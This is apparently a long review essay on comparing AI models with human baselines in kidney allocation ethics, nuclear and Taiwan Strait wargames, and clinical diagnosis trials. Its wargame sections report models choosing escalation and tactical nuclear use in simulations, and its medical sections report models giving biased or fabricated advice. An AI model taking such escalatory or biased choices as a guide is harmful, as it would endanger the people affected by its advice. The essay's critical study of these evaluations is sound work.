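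Even if the hypothesis is correct, a medic's trust does not show that the decisions are good. A medic who favours soldiers from his own unit may well trust a system that does the same, but the wounded have not agreed to be treated by his priorities. Those priorities may also be illegal, because Article 12 of the First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to justify treating some of the wounded before others. A good match with a chosen person is strong evidence that developers can control which values a model applies, but somebody still has to decide which people, and which of their tendencies, the model should copy.

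### Prejudiced and unstable majorities

The same problem arises when models are judged against public preferences. If most people in a region would rather give a kidney to a patient of their own ethnic group, a model that reproduces this prejudice scores higher than one that doesn't.

People seldom state such a preference openly. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the American public about kidney allocation. Almost all said without prompting that race, gender and religion should not count, but they disagreed about criminal records. Some wanted serious violent crimes to lower a patient's priority, while others objected, partly because biases in society could then affect who gets a kidney. So a majority could disadvantage a group by voting for a rule that doesn't mention that group.

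Opinions can also be unstable. Four of the 20 people interviewed changed their minds during the interview, and six were unsure of some of their judgements. The sample is too small to show how common this is among the public, but Keswani and colleagues point to an earlier study in which many people answered the same kidney question differently on different occasions. Like disagreement among experts, this inconsistency limits the score a model can reach. If a woman gives her usual answer to a question 90% of the time, even a perfect model of her will predict only 90% of her answers. Unless researchers ask people the same question twice, they can't tell how much of a model's error comes from the model and how much from people's inconsistency.

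People who agree on a choice may have different reasons for it. Most participants thought time on the waiting list mattered, some because it was a sign of urgency, some because it measured how long the patient had suffered, and others because they saw it as a matter of taking turns. All of them might choose John over a patient who joined the list last year, but if John were the healthier of the two, those who cared about urgency would probably switch. A model that has learned people's choices but not their reasons may therefore match them on one set of pairs and fail on the next.

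However, some changes of mind are improvements. A participant who revises her view after learning how long people survive on dialysis has a better-informed opinion, and it would be odd to use her earlier one as the standard. A survey in *Position* (2026) asks people about an AI that reasons as they would want to if they had enough time and information. Nobody can directly observe what people would choose under those conditions, but researchers can get closer to it by giving participants the relevant facts, letting them discuss the case and asking again a week later. This costs far more than an online survey.

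### Principles as limits and ideals as targets

Principles don't change with public opinion, but they can conflict, as they do over Maria and John. Critics conclude that a researcher can justify almost any choice by picking a suitable principle. This criticism is fair when researchers choose the principle after seeing the results, but it has less force if they state beforehand which principles apply and how much each one counts.

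Conflicting principles can also rule out the same choices. None of the four gives a reason to prefer a patient because of race, and most favour the same patient if that patient would gain more years, is sicker, is younger and has waited longer. This suggests using principles to limit the acceptable choices and public preferences to guide the choice within those limits. For Maria and John, a test might accept either patient or a lottery, but fail a model whose answer changes when the names are changed to suggest a different ethnicity. People will still disagree about where to set the limits, for instance over past smoking, but they can debate this publicly before the test.

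Another objection is that judging models against an ideal nobody meets could keep a useful system out of hospitals. One such ideal is that a patient's race must never change a treatment decision. Suppose that changing only the patient's race alters doctors' decisions in 6 of 100 pairs of cases and a model's decisions in 2. A hospital that required full compliance would reject the model, even though doctors break the rule three times as often.

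Defenders of ideals can accept this point, because a model doesn't have to meet an ideal to pass. If the ideal is zero, the doctors miss it by 6 and the model by 2, so the model is an improvement, but its developers should keep working on it. Comparing the model only with doctors would show the improvement but not the remaining gap.

Judging a model against an ethical principle can also reveal errors it shares with people, which a human baseline can't do. A model trained on the decisions of doctors who used the race-adjusted kidney formula would have agreed with them almost perfectly, while delaying Black patients' access to transplants in every hospital that relied on it. Judging the model against the principle of equal access to transplants would reveal this error.

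This argument works best for principles that people accept once they see the consequences, as US transplant authorities did when they barred the formula. It is weaker where the disagreement remains after reflection. The people who gave the kidney to the patient who had never smoked may have shared an error that the models avoided, or they may have held a reasonable view about responsibility that the models lack. Showing that they were wrong would require an argument against holding patients responsible for their past behaviour, which comparing their choices with the models' cannot provide.

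## Judging crisis decisions against expert wargame players

Decisions in a military crisis involve conflicts of values, like the choice between two kidney patients, but they are much harder to check against events. A hospital can follow a thousand triage patients and count how many became critically ill. The wargaming specialists Panda and Reddie (2026) point out in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that there are no nuclear wars between states to observe, so researchers have no such record for nuclear crises.

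A longer record of crises would help less than one might expect. Suppose a president threatens a nuclear strike, and the threat has a 10% chance of starting a war. Nine times out of ten, the other side will back down and the decision will look like a success, whether or not the risk was acceptable.

Wargame designers often make decisions harder on purpose by giving players no best move, as Lamparth and colleagues did. The players' choices then show how they weigh competing aims, rather than only whether they can find an obvious right answer. Comparing a model with expert players in such a game can therefore show how far its choices differ from theirs, but not whose choices were better.

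### A Taiwan Strait game with 214 experts

The wargame by Lamparth and colleagues is still the main direct comparison. The 48 human teams included people from universities, government, the armed forces and the intelligence agencies. The president gave them three priorities, in order: protect American service members, limit damage to the carrier group, and avoid escalating the crisis with China.

The game had two moves. In the first, the teams recommended a response and set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The researchers varied the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training from team to team. The second move began after the president had used the weapon, regardless of the team's advice, and a misfire had caused casualties among the Chinese militia. Each team then planned for a China that wanted either to escalate or to keep the status quo.

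Three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, played the same game. Each model simulated a whole team by writing a discussion among six players with stated backgrounds and then choosing the team's actions. The researchers ran each set-up 80 times.

GPT-3.5 matched the human expert teams on 16 of the 21 actions, GPT-4 on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. A match means that the researchers found no statistically significant difference in how often the model and the humans chose the action. With 48 human teams and 80 simulated ones, the usual formula gives a threshold for significance of about 18 percentage points for an action that half the teams choose. An action chosen by 50% of the human teams and 65% of the simulated teams could therefore easily have counted as a match.

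Counting matches also gives every action the same weight. GPT-3.5 had the most matches, but it was more likely than the two newer models to fire at the Chinese vessels and to let the AI weapon operate fully automatically. Differing from the experts on either of these actions is far more serious than differing on how much to raise defence production.

These differences would be easier to interpret if researchers also measured how much the experts differ among themselves, which they could do by splitting the 48 teams at random into two groups and comparing them.

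### Why "more aggressive" is too simple

In the first move, all three models chose to hold fire unless fired upon more often than the experts did. GPT-4 and GPT-4o also used the AI weapon more often than the experts, but only for automated targeting. So the same simulated teams could be more willing than the experts to use a risky new weapon but less willing to shoot first.

The second move had no clear pattern, though all three models chose to increase domestic defence production more often than the experts did. GPT-3.5 also chose more often to call up reserves or draft civilians, GPT-4 to do domestic intelligence work, and GPT-4o to run clandestine operations.

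Lamparth and colleagues also calculated an aggressiveness score, which is the number of aggressive actions a team chose minus the number of de-escalatory ones. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 became more aggressive, and closer to the human level, when they wrote out a discussion before deciding, which implies that they were milder than the experts when they answered directly. GPT-4o tended to become more aggressive than the experts as the discussion grew longer. A researcher could therefore report that GPT-4 was milder than the experts or about as aggressive, depending only on whether the prompt told it to write out a discussion first.

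The best evidence that the models are more aggressive than the experts comes from teams that began with de-escalatory actions. Among these, expert teams had a 65% chance of turning aggressive in the second move (95% interval 50% to 78%), compared with 73% for GPT-4, 85% for GPT-3.5 and 86% for GPT-4o. Given the width of that interval, the gap between the experts and GPT-4 could easily be chance, though the gap for GPT-4o is less likely to be.

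The models also failed to reproduce the variety among human players. Describing every player on a simulated team as a strict pacifist, or every player as an aggressive sociopath, did not significantly change the team's choices. The simulated players rarely disagreed with one another, even when the researchers stressed in the prompt that they had to argue their way to an agreement. A model can therefore match the average of 48 teams and still fail to show a planner how a hawkish government would differ from a cautious one.

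### A newer comparison, with students

All three of those models are long out of date. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from early 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3, but compared them with MBA students rather than security experts. The students had played four simulations in their courses, three about tensions in the Arctic, the Middle East and the Taiwan Strait, and one about a wildfire in the United States. In each round, a group playing one country or organisation chose an economic, a security and a political action, each from a list of three to six options.

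In the first round, the models chose the same action as the students between 25% (Grok 4.1) and 54% (Gemini 3) of the time. In the second round, they did so 16% to 33% of the time. Random guessing among three to six options would match the students 17% to 33% of the time, so the models' second-round choices were hardly closer to the students' than random guesses.

Solopova and colleagues suggest that models and people diverge as a crisis becomes more complicated, but the study's design could explain the divergence more simply. The students heard and discussed the results of the first round before they chose again, while the model had to answer both rounds in one reply, so it had no results to react to. The model also had to decide for every country, whereas each student group played only one. Finally, models and students agreed most on the wildfire, which had no second round, so its absence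 lowered the average agreement in that round.

Only one group of students made each decision, so nobody knows whether two groups would have matched each other more often than Gemini matched the students, which was 54% of the time. The students' actions were in the middle of the range for severity. The students and all the models chose harsher actions in the second round, so the results don't support a general claim that only models escalate.

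### Nuclear games without human players

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games as the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital.

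At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or withdrawing, even when losing. The mildest action the models chose, in 6.9% of decisions, was to return their forces to their pre-crisis positions.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with a deadline:

| GPT-5.2 | No deadline | Deadline of 12 to 20 turns |
|---|---|---|
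| Used tactical nuclear weapons | 17% | 100% |
| Beat another model | 0 of 4 games | 6 of 8 games |
| Typical (median) peak action | Moving nuclear weapons forward | Between threatening cities and a final nuclear warning |

Payne concludes that a model that looks restrained under one time frame may be dangerous under another, and that safety tests should vary the time frame. That is good advice, although the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of time. As Payne acknowledges, the games with deadlines used certain scenarios, such as a race for minerals or a threat to the regime's survival, and the games without deadlines used others. Running each scenario both with and without a deadline would separate the effect of the deadline from the effect of the scenario.

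The rules also rewarded escalation. Each turn, the side that took the more escalatory action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game outright. Losing forces made a side weaker, but deaths were not part of the victory conditions. A player who worked this out from the changing balance of territory would have had good reason never to concede.

In one scenario, both leaders read in their briefings that whoever struck first would probably survive, and that success required "decisive nuclear action". Gemini chose all-out nuclear war in that scenario, the only time any model did so deliberately. GPT-5.2 reached the same level twice, but only because the game sometimes raised a nuclear action by one to three steps to simulate an accident. Payne's totals include those two cases, so some of the tactical strikes counted toward the 95% figure may also be accidents.

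The larger problem is that no people played. Experts with the same briefings, rules and deadlines might have used nuclear weapons in 20% of games, which would make the models look reckless, or in 90%, which would make them look ordinary. Payne compares the models with the "nuclear taboo", the norm that has kept states from using nuclear weapons since 1945. But this compares players in a game with leaders in real crises, so the game itself could explain the difference. Payne also acknowledges that the taboo may be weaker than it looks, because it has been tested only in the crises that happened to occur.

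Payne also cannot take a human baseline from the Taiwan Strait game, which had no nuclear options. The paper summarises that study as finding models "significantly more aggressive" than the experts, but the study's mixed results do not support so strong a claim.

### Fifty words that halve the escalation

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, measured how much of a model's escalation depends on how researchers set up the game. They rebuilt the eight-nation game in which Rivera and colleagues had found that models tend to escalate, and ran it with Mistral 7B, a small open model with little safety training. Actions scored from −2 points, for moves such as opening peace talks, to 60 points, for a nuclear attack.

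They tried lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks its words. Separately, they added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800. In one addition, they asked the model to think privately about balancing its aims against the risk of provoking others. In another, they asked it to think about ways to de-escalate.

| Set-up | Average escalation score | Change |
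|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, temperature 1 | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | −38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | −48% |
| Added thinking about risk | 4.61 | −28% |
| Added thinking about de-escalation | 2.76 | −57% |

With the de-escalation wording, nuclear attacks disappeared from the ten simulations. A short summary of research on escalation lowered the score by only 8%.

Elbaum and Panter argue that calls to keep language models out of national security work are therefore premature. Their results show that a tendency to escalate can be specific to a particular combination of model, prompt and settings. But if 50 well-chosen words can halve the score, a carelessly written briefing might double it, which is a concern if staff write briefings in a hurry. The score also doesn't measure whether a nation achieved its aims, as Elbaum and Panter accept, so a nation that gave up its territory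 at the first threat would get a very good score.

The same sensitivity makes it harder to compare models with people. If the de-escalation wording made a model escalate less than the experts, the researchers would still have to find out what the experts would do after reading the same 50 words.

### What human wargames can and cannot supply

Panda and Reddie wrote partly in response to the headlines about Payne's games. They argue that a game between language models provides data about language models but little evidence of how people would behave in a nuclear crisis. They describe a wargame as a method for studying human judgement under pressure. Much of its value comes from how a team reaches its decision and from the discussion afterwards, when players explain what they were thinking.

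Panda and Reddie also offer an explanation for why models escalate. Published writing on nuclear strategy focuses on threats and resolve, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on being believed. Officials express their doubts in private, so those doubts never reach a training set. Panda and Reddie present this explanation as plausible and don't claim to have tested it.

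Their objection is strong against using models to predict how humans would act in a crisis, but much weaker against testing the models themselves, which Payne was also doing. A defence ministry considering a model as an adviser needs data about that model, but it also needs human players to learn what its present advisers would have said.

Older wargames are one possible source of human baselines. Reid Pauly's *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018) uses declassified records and finds that American officials and officers who took part in Cold War games were generally reluctant to use nuclear weapons. John Emery (2021) studied 1950s political and military games at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Lamparth and colleagues cite his work as finding that when the US military tried replacing human players with computer models, play became more "rational" but nuclear use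 increased. The suggested explanation is that the computers lacked moral values and empathy.

That is weak evidence about Payne's result, even though it sounds like a forerunner. A 1950s computer model has almost nothing in common with a language model trained on human writing. The Cold War players also faced different enemies, weapons and alliances, and their games did not award territory to whichever side escalated further. If officials used nuclear weapons in, say, one old game in ten, the difference between that rate and 95% could come from the players, the scenario, the rules or the number of turns.

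Human players also know they are in a game. They may be bolder because nobody will die, or more careful because their colleagues are watching. Panda and Reddie believe, based more on experience than on systematic data, that wargames overstate people's willingness to use nuclear weapons. If they are right, a model that matched expert players exactly would still be more willing to use nuclear weapons than real leaders are. Having people and models play the same game removes differences in scenario and rules, but the model is still being compared with people who are playing a game.

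Sometimes the right human standard is a particular adversary. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a November 2025 game in which ChatGPT 4.0 played Russia against 15 defence attachés and senior officers from NATO countries. The crisis began when Russia anchored a drilling platform in Norwegian waters near Svalbard. The organisers could not recruit Kremlin officials for comparison, so they asked the attachés and outside experts on Russia whether the model's behaviour was plausible.

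The experts recognised the model's use of deniable pressure and invented legal claims, but found it too measured. It never made a nuclear threat or took a disproportionate step out of anger, as they thought real Russian leaders might. This restraint may have come from the prompt rather than the model, because the prompt penalised escalation and did not describe President Putin's appetite for risk. The experts' criticism still shows that avoiding nuclear threats, which may be good in an adviser, can be a flaw in a simulated opponent because it may leave the players unprepared.

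### A benchmark without correct answers

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) had no answer key or human players. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, and 76 of them ask how far a nuclear-armed state should escalate. The rest are about arms control, whether a state should seek nuclear weapons, and how hard to press another state that is seeking them. The researchers turned the scenarios into 9,514 prompts by changing the country that the model advises and adding sentences that raise the pressure. Eight models each answered every prompt five times.

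In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear force. Models recommended threatening or using nuclear force in between 8% (ERNIE 4.5) and 23% (GLM-4.7) of their answers. Nearly all of these recommendations were for threats, and every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers.

That figure can be consistent with Payne's 95% because the two measure different things. Payne counted games in which either side used a nuclear weapon, and an average game had about 16 turns, or 31 decisions by the two sides together. If each decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, nearly half of such games would include it. Payne's rules and briefings, and the way each side reacts to the other, could account for much of the remaining gap. So a low rate of nuclear use per answer doesn't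 guarantee a low rate over a long crisis.

Averaged across the models, the nuclear options made up 31% of answers when the model advised North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States. These differences may be correct because states have different nuclear policies, whereas a similar change after swapping the patient's race in a triage test would be evidence of bias. Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, and some models cited China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Jensen and colleagues decline to call the differences bias, since that would require a neutral standard for how each state ought to act.

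Adding sentences about the risk to the country's survival and the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike had a smaller effect, significantly increasing the nuclear share for only three of the eight models, by at most 8 percentage points. The large effect of wording on Mistral 7B may therefore not hold for bigger models, though the two studies used different wording and very different games.

### What consistency can replace

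Researchers can check whether a model answers consistently even without a right answer or a human baseline. Across the eight models, all five runs gave the same answer on 43% of the escalation prompts, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 72% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On 24% of prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

The 43% figure depends on how many times the researchers ran each prompt. A model that gave its most common answer 85% of the time on every prompt would give five identical answers on about 44% of prompts, but ten identical answers on only 20%. The researchers also shuffled the options each time, so some of the disagreement may come from their order rather than from chance.

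Running a model several times on the same scenario can reveal some errors without an answer key. If the scenario has one right answer and the model recommends a nuclear threat in three runs and no escalation in two, at least two of the five answers are wrong, so its accuracy on those runs is at most 60%. A ministry could likewise run each question several times and send those with conflicting answers to its staff. This would catch many of DeepSeek's nuclear recommendations, 78% of which came from prompts where other runs gave a non-nuclear answer.

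But a model can pass the check and still give bad answers. A model that recommended a nuclear strike every time would be perfectly consistent. Gemini was the most consistent of the eight models on escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers. A developer can also make a model more consistent by lowering its temperature, which reduces variation without improving the model's most likely answer.

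Inconsistency is not always a fault. If two options are equally defensible, a model that alternates between them makes no mistake, just as a lottery between two patients with equal claims may be fair. But inconsistency is a problem when the model acts as an adviser, because an official who asks once sees a single confident recommendation and cannot tell that the next run would have contradicted it.

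It is unknown whether 43% is worse than people would manage. Jensen and colleagues did not collect experts' answers to the same scenarios, because experts disagree so sharply that it would take a large and varied group, but they want future studies to do so. Some of those experts would also have to answer the same questions again weeks later, with the options reordered. Researchers could then compare how often an expert repeats an answer with how often two runs of a model agree. This would provide a human baseline for consistency even if the experts never agreed on what the state should do.

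## What makes a comparison between people and models fair

Comparing a model with triage nurses, expert panels or wargame players can mislead if the people and the model took different tests. Both need the same cases, information, tools, time, answer format and scoring, and the people tested have to represent the group that the claim is about.

In *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) concluded that current methods are neither rigorous nor well documented enough to measure the gap between people and models reliably, although claims of "super-human" performance are common. They used research on measurement and AI evaluation to recommend how to design, run and report a human baseline, then checked 115 published baselines against a checklist of those recommendations.

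Documentation matters because readers can't spot an unfair condition that nobody reported. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of models' chemical and biological abilities, developers should state the number of human participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they could use and how their test differed from the model's. Developers without a human baseline should explain why. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three developers' reports from spring 2025 against the whole standard. The developers reported many of the details inconsistently and omitted a few.

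### How unequal conditions tilt the result

Suppose a doctor and a model are equally good, and each gets 90% of routine cases and 50% of hard ones right. If the model sees 80 routine cases and 20 hard ones, and the doctor sees the reverse, the model will score 82% and the doctor 58%.

One side can have more information even when both judge the same patients. *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with AMIE, a Google model built for diagnosis, on 302 difficult published cases. The clinicians saw the images and tables in each case report, while AMIE read only the main text. AMIE still did better, so this inequality can't explain its lead. It would have been a much bigger problem if AMIE had seen more than the clinicians.

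The tools participants use can change what a human baseline measures. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can build AI agents, let its human participants use an AI coding assistant running Claude Opus 4.8, the same model they were competing against. This comparison is useful to a company whose programmers already work this way, but the human scores don't measure what people can do on their own.

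A tight time limit usually hurts people more than models, because a model can read a long record in seconds. A cap on how much a model may write before answering can hurt the model. The answer format also matters, as the replication of the ChatGPT Health study showed, so it is unfair to compare a doctor who replies in prose with a model that must pick a letter.

The choice of summary score can favour either side. *AppSci-Bench* compared two human attempts at each task with the average of three successful attempts by the AI agent, and the agent trailed the stronger human attempt on most tasks. But the better of two attempts will usually beat an average even if both sides are equally skilled. If scores vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, the better of two attempts will average about 5.6 points above the mean. Averaging only successful attempts favours the agent, because it leaves out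 the agent's failures.

The right human sample depends on the claim. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, which suits a claim about people in general. But most adults have never triaged a patient, so outperforming them at triage would be little evidence of how a model compares with nurses. Medical students can also be a weak baseline. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students working without a model chose the correct diagnosis 32.4% of the time, and none of the 34 recognised a rare disease of the blood vessels. Testing more students would make that figure more precise, but it still wouldn't show how well rheumatologists diagnose.

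*Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with Kenyan clinicians on 507 vignettes written in Kenya, so the human sample matched the setting. The physicians who rated the answers did not know which came from models. These clinicians are a good baseline for a model used in a Kenyan clinic, but they would be a poor one for a model used in a Boston hospital.

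### Microsoft's diagnostic system and 21 doctors

In June 2025, Microsoft announced that its AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) had diagnosed difficult cases more than four times as accurately as experienced doctors. The system has one language model play a panel of five doctors, including one who ranks the likely diseases and one who challenges the leading theory.

In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) built the test from 304 teaching cases in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case opens with a two- or three-sentence summary. The doctor or system asks questions, orders tests and then commits to one diagnosis. A separate model, the Gatekeeper, holds the case file and reveals a finding only when asked for it. If the file has no result for a test, the Gatekeeper invents one that fits the case.

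The 21 doctors, from the United States and Britain, had a median of 12 years' experience. Their average accuracy was 19.9%, and the best doctor reached 41%. MAI-DxO, running on OpenAI's o3 (since superseded), reached 85.5% at its most accurate setting. At that setting, it ordered far more tests than the doctors did, at an estimated $7,184 per case compared with their $2,963. But a cheaper setting reached 79.9% for about $2,400 per case, so extra testing does not explain the lead.

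Several other conditions were reasonably fair. Both sides started from the same summaries and questioned the same Gatekeeper. The doctors attempted only the 56 most recent cases, while the system's headline score covers all 304, but the AI systems tended to do better on those 56. A model based on o3 marked the answers, which might have favoured a system also based on o3. But when Microsoft's physicians regraded 112 diagnoses, they disagreed with only five of the model's marks, and thought four of those five were too strict.

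Time is harder to judge. The doctors had no time limit on any case, but the researchers asked them to complete as many as they could, and some may have rushed. They averaged 36 cases at about 12 minutes each, or roughly seven hours of work.

The main dispute is about tools. Nori and colleagues wanted to measure the doctors' own ability, so they barred them from search engines, language models and other online medical sources. They explained that a search might turn up the answer, because the cases are published online, and that some search engines show AI-generated summaries. King and Nori (2025) add in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* that the doctors worked without colleagues or textbooks, and call this a fair comparison with "raw human performance".

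In *AI vs doctors*, Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) reply that such resources define modern medical practice. According to Periop Leader (2025), David Sontag of MIT made a similar point to Wired, although he considered the study's methods rigorous.

Microsoft had a good reason to keep the doctors away from the published answers, but it could have given them an offline library that left those cases out. Banning reference material also puts doctors at a greater disadvantage than the model. The model can still use what it learned from medical writing in training, while a family doctor who normally looks up rare diseases has to work from memory. The 2025 result therefore supports a claim about what generalists can do unaided, but not about how doctors perform at work.

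The experiment by McDuff and colleagues suggests roughly how much the ban lowered the doctors' scores, because it used cases from the same journal series. Clinicians first listed possible diagnoses unaided, then revised their lists using search engines and standard references. Their revisions added the correct diagnosis in 37 cases and removed it in 12, a net gain of 8 percentage points. A similar gain would have raised the score of Microsoft's doctors to about 28%, still far below the system's.

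Microsoft later ran the comparison with reference materials allowed and published it in *Science* in October 2026. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* reports these scores:

| Test | Reference materials for doctors | MAI-DxO | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal cases, 2025 | Barred | 85.5% | 19.9% |
| Journal cases, 2026 | Allowed | 83.2% | 36.1% |
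| Emergency department cases, 2026 | Allowed | 80.3% | 46.8% |

The system's lead on the journal cases fell from 66 points to 47. Access to references may not explain the whole drop, since the doctors and cases may also have differed. The critics were right that the 2025 figures overstated the gap, but most of it remained.

The choice of doctors is a more lasting problem. Of the original 21, 17 were primary care doctors and four were hospital generalists, who would refer many of these patients to a specialist. UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* notes that the 2026 comparison also left out the specialists and teams who usually handle such cases. Nori and colleagues ask whether the right comparison is with one doctor or a whole hospital team. MAI-DxO imitates a team, so comparing it with doctors working alone doesn't show how much of its lead would remain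 against a real team.

The number of doctors matters less than which doctors they were, though Carvalho and colleagues also object that 21 is too few. Even if individual scores had a standard deviation of 15 points, the average for 21 doctors would be uncertain by only about 7 points either way.

The emergency cases are closer to ordinary practice, but they are a selected group. According to Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis*, the records cover admitted patients with an identifiable complaint and a final diagnosis. Clinicians reviewed 71 of the records and corrected the diagnosis in 13. If the unreviewed records contain errors at the same rate, a perfect diagnostician would score about 82% on them.

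### What a written case leaves out

Giving people and models the same text makes the test equal, but it deprives people of more information, because they normally see and examine the patient. Toma and Yusupov (2026), in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, argue that such studies test reading comprehension and that the comparison was "rigged from the outset".

A text-only comparison can be fair if the claim is only about reading records, as when a hospital wants a second opinion on a file. Toma and Yusupov accept text-only tests that researchers openly present as a restricted condition. Their objection is much stronger when the claim is about bedside care. The written record also contains things that a person had to notice first. A model that reads "patient appears distressed" relies on a nurse's observation, and its score doesn't show how it would do if nobody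 had written that down.

Some tests don't let models ask follow-up questions, an objection OpenAI raised after the ChatGPT Health study. Microsoft's Gatekeeper lets both doctors and models ask them, but it answers in clinical language and never forgets a symptom, whereas real patients often describe symptoms vaguely or leave out the important one. The test therefore gives doctors little credit for being good at drawing out a history, and it doesn't penalize models that struggle with confused patients.

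As in a wargame, neither the doctors nor the models face real consequences. Microsoft put a price on each test to discourage careless ordering, but a price poorly reflects the pain or delay a test can cause. Real stakes could make doctors more attentive or lead them to order more tests to protect themselves, so we can't assume that simulations always understate their ability.

Like the Boston study of admitted patients, the 2025 test included no one who was healthy or had a harmless condition, so Nori and colleagues could not measure false alarms.

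### When the real choice is a clinician with the model

Many hospitals are deciding whether to give clinicians a model, not whether to replace them with one. These hospitals need to compare clinicians who have the model with clinicians who don't. They can't predict the result from separate scores for the model and the clinicians, even if the test that produced those scores was fair.

Suppose a doctor working alone gets 70 of 100 cases right and a model gets 85. The model is right on 25 of the 30 cases the doctor gets wrong, and wrong on 10 of the 70 the doctor gets right. If the doctor follows the model's advice in 5 of those 25 cases and is misled by it in 5 of those 10, the doctor still gets 70 right. The advice doesn't improve the doctor's accuracy, even though the model is more accurate than the doctor.

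In a 2024 trial that Toma and Yusupov summarise, fifty physicians diagnosed written cases with conventional resources, and half of them could also use GPT-4, a model from 2023. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* gives a 95% interval for the effect of access to GPT-4, from 4 percentage points worse to 8 points better. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who worked without it.

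The same review describes a trial in which 92 physicians chose treatments and next steps instead of diagnoses. Access to GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 points but added about two minutes per case. How clinicians use a model may also matter. UCSF's *CODEX Digest* (2026) describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which the doctor and the AI each gave an independent opinion, and the AI then set out where they agreed and differed. This improved the doctors' accuracy whichever opinion came first, but according to *AI Consilium* (2026), the pair did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

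All three trials used written cases, but Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, studied real patients at 16 clinics in Kenya. They randomised 103 clinical officers, who have three years of training and provide much of the country's primary care, to work with or without a model built into the medical record. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

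Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the group with the model and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the group without it. However, one clinic supplied 23% of the first group but only 9% of the second. After adjusting for clinic and clinical officer, the researchers estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with the model, with a 95% interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. So the trial did not show a benefit, but it does not rule out a modest one.

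The officers with the model wrote better notes, and expert reviewers more often judged their diagnoses and treatment plans appropriate. A study that measured only these results would have reported a clear success. Agweyu and colleagues note that detecting modest differences in deaths and hospital admissions could take more than 100,000 patients, which helps explain why researchers so often rely on scores for written work instead.

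The trial also suggests that some of the potential benefit may have been lost because officers often didn't fully follow the model's advice. Experts reviewed the advice in 1,000 cases where the model had raised its most serious alert, and judged 92% of it mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. The officers followed it fully in 20% of the cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts considered the officers' decisions about whether to follow it justified in only 28% of the cases.

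Clinicians can also adopt bad advice from a model. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, an earlier review of 1,469 records from 16 Kenyan clinics, found harmful recommendations in 115, and 67 of those recommendations ended up in the final notes. Specialists may be better at catching such errors. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists reported clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of AMIE's responses, but they usually spotted them and made fewer errors overall with the model than without it. The choice of human sample therefore matters as much when people use a model as when they are compared with one, and a clinic run by clinical officers can't rely on results from cardiologists.

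## The case that models need only be less biased than people

Nurses and doctors already treat some groups of patients worse than others. Some people conclude that a model only needs to be less biased than the staff who make the decisions now. Suppose the nurses in an emergency department miss 16 of every 100 emergencies among women and 10 of every 100 among men, and a model would miss 11 and 9. The model is still biased against women, but a hospital that rejected it for that reason would miss five more of every 100 emergencies among women and one more of every 100 among men.

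*Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care* makes a cautious version of this argument. It reports bias in between 26% and 33% of GPT-4o's answers to questions designed to provoke it, but warns against assuming that clinicians would have done much better.

The argument also holds only if the model is about as accurate as the people it would replace, because a model can treat everyone equally and still be useless. When Young and Matthews told Gemini-3-Flash to reason step by step through their triage cases, the shares of women and men it rated as urgent differed by only 0.2 percentage points, because it put 93% of all patients at level 1.

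### Biased employers and a biased algorithm

In *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People*, Mullainathan (2019) compares two studies he co-wrote. In the first, published in 2004, the researchers answered real job advertisements with invented résumés, half of them with distinctively Black names. Résumés with white names received 50% more calls for interviews.

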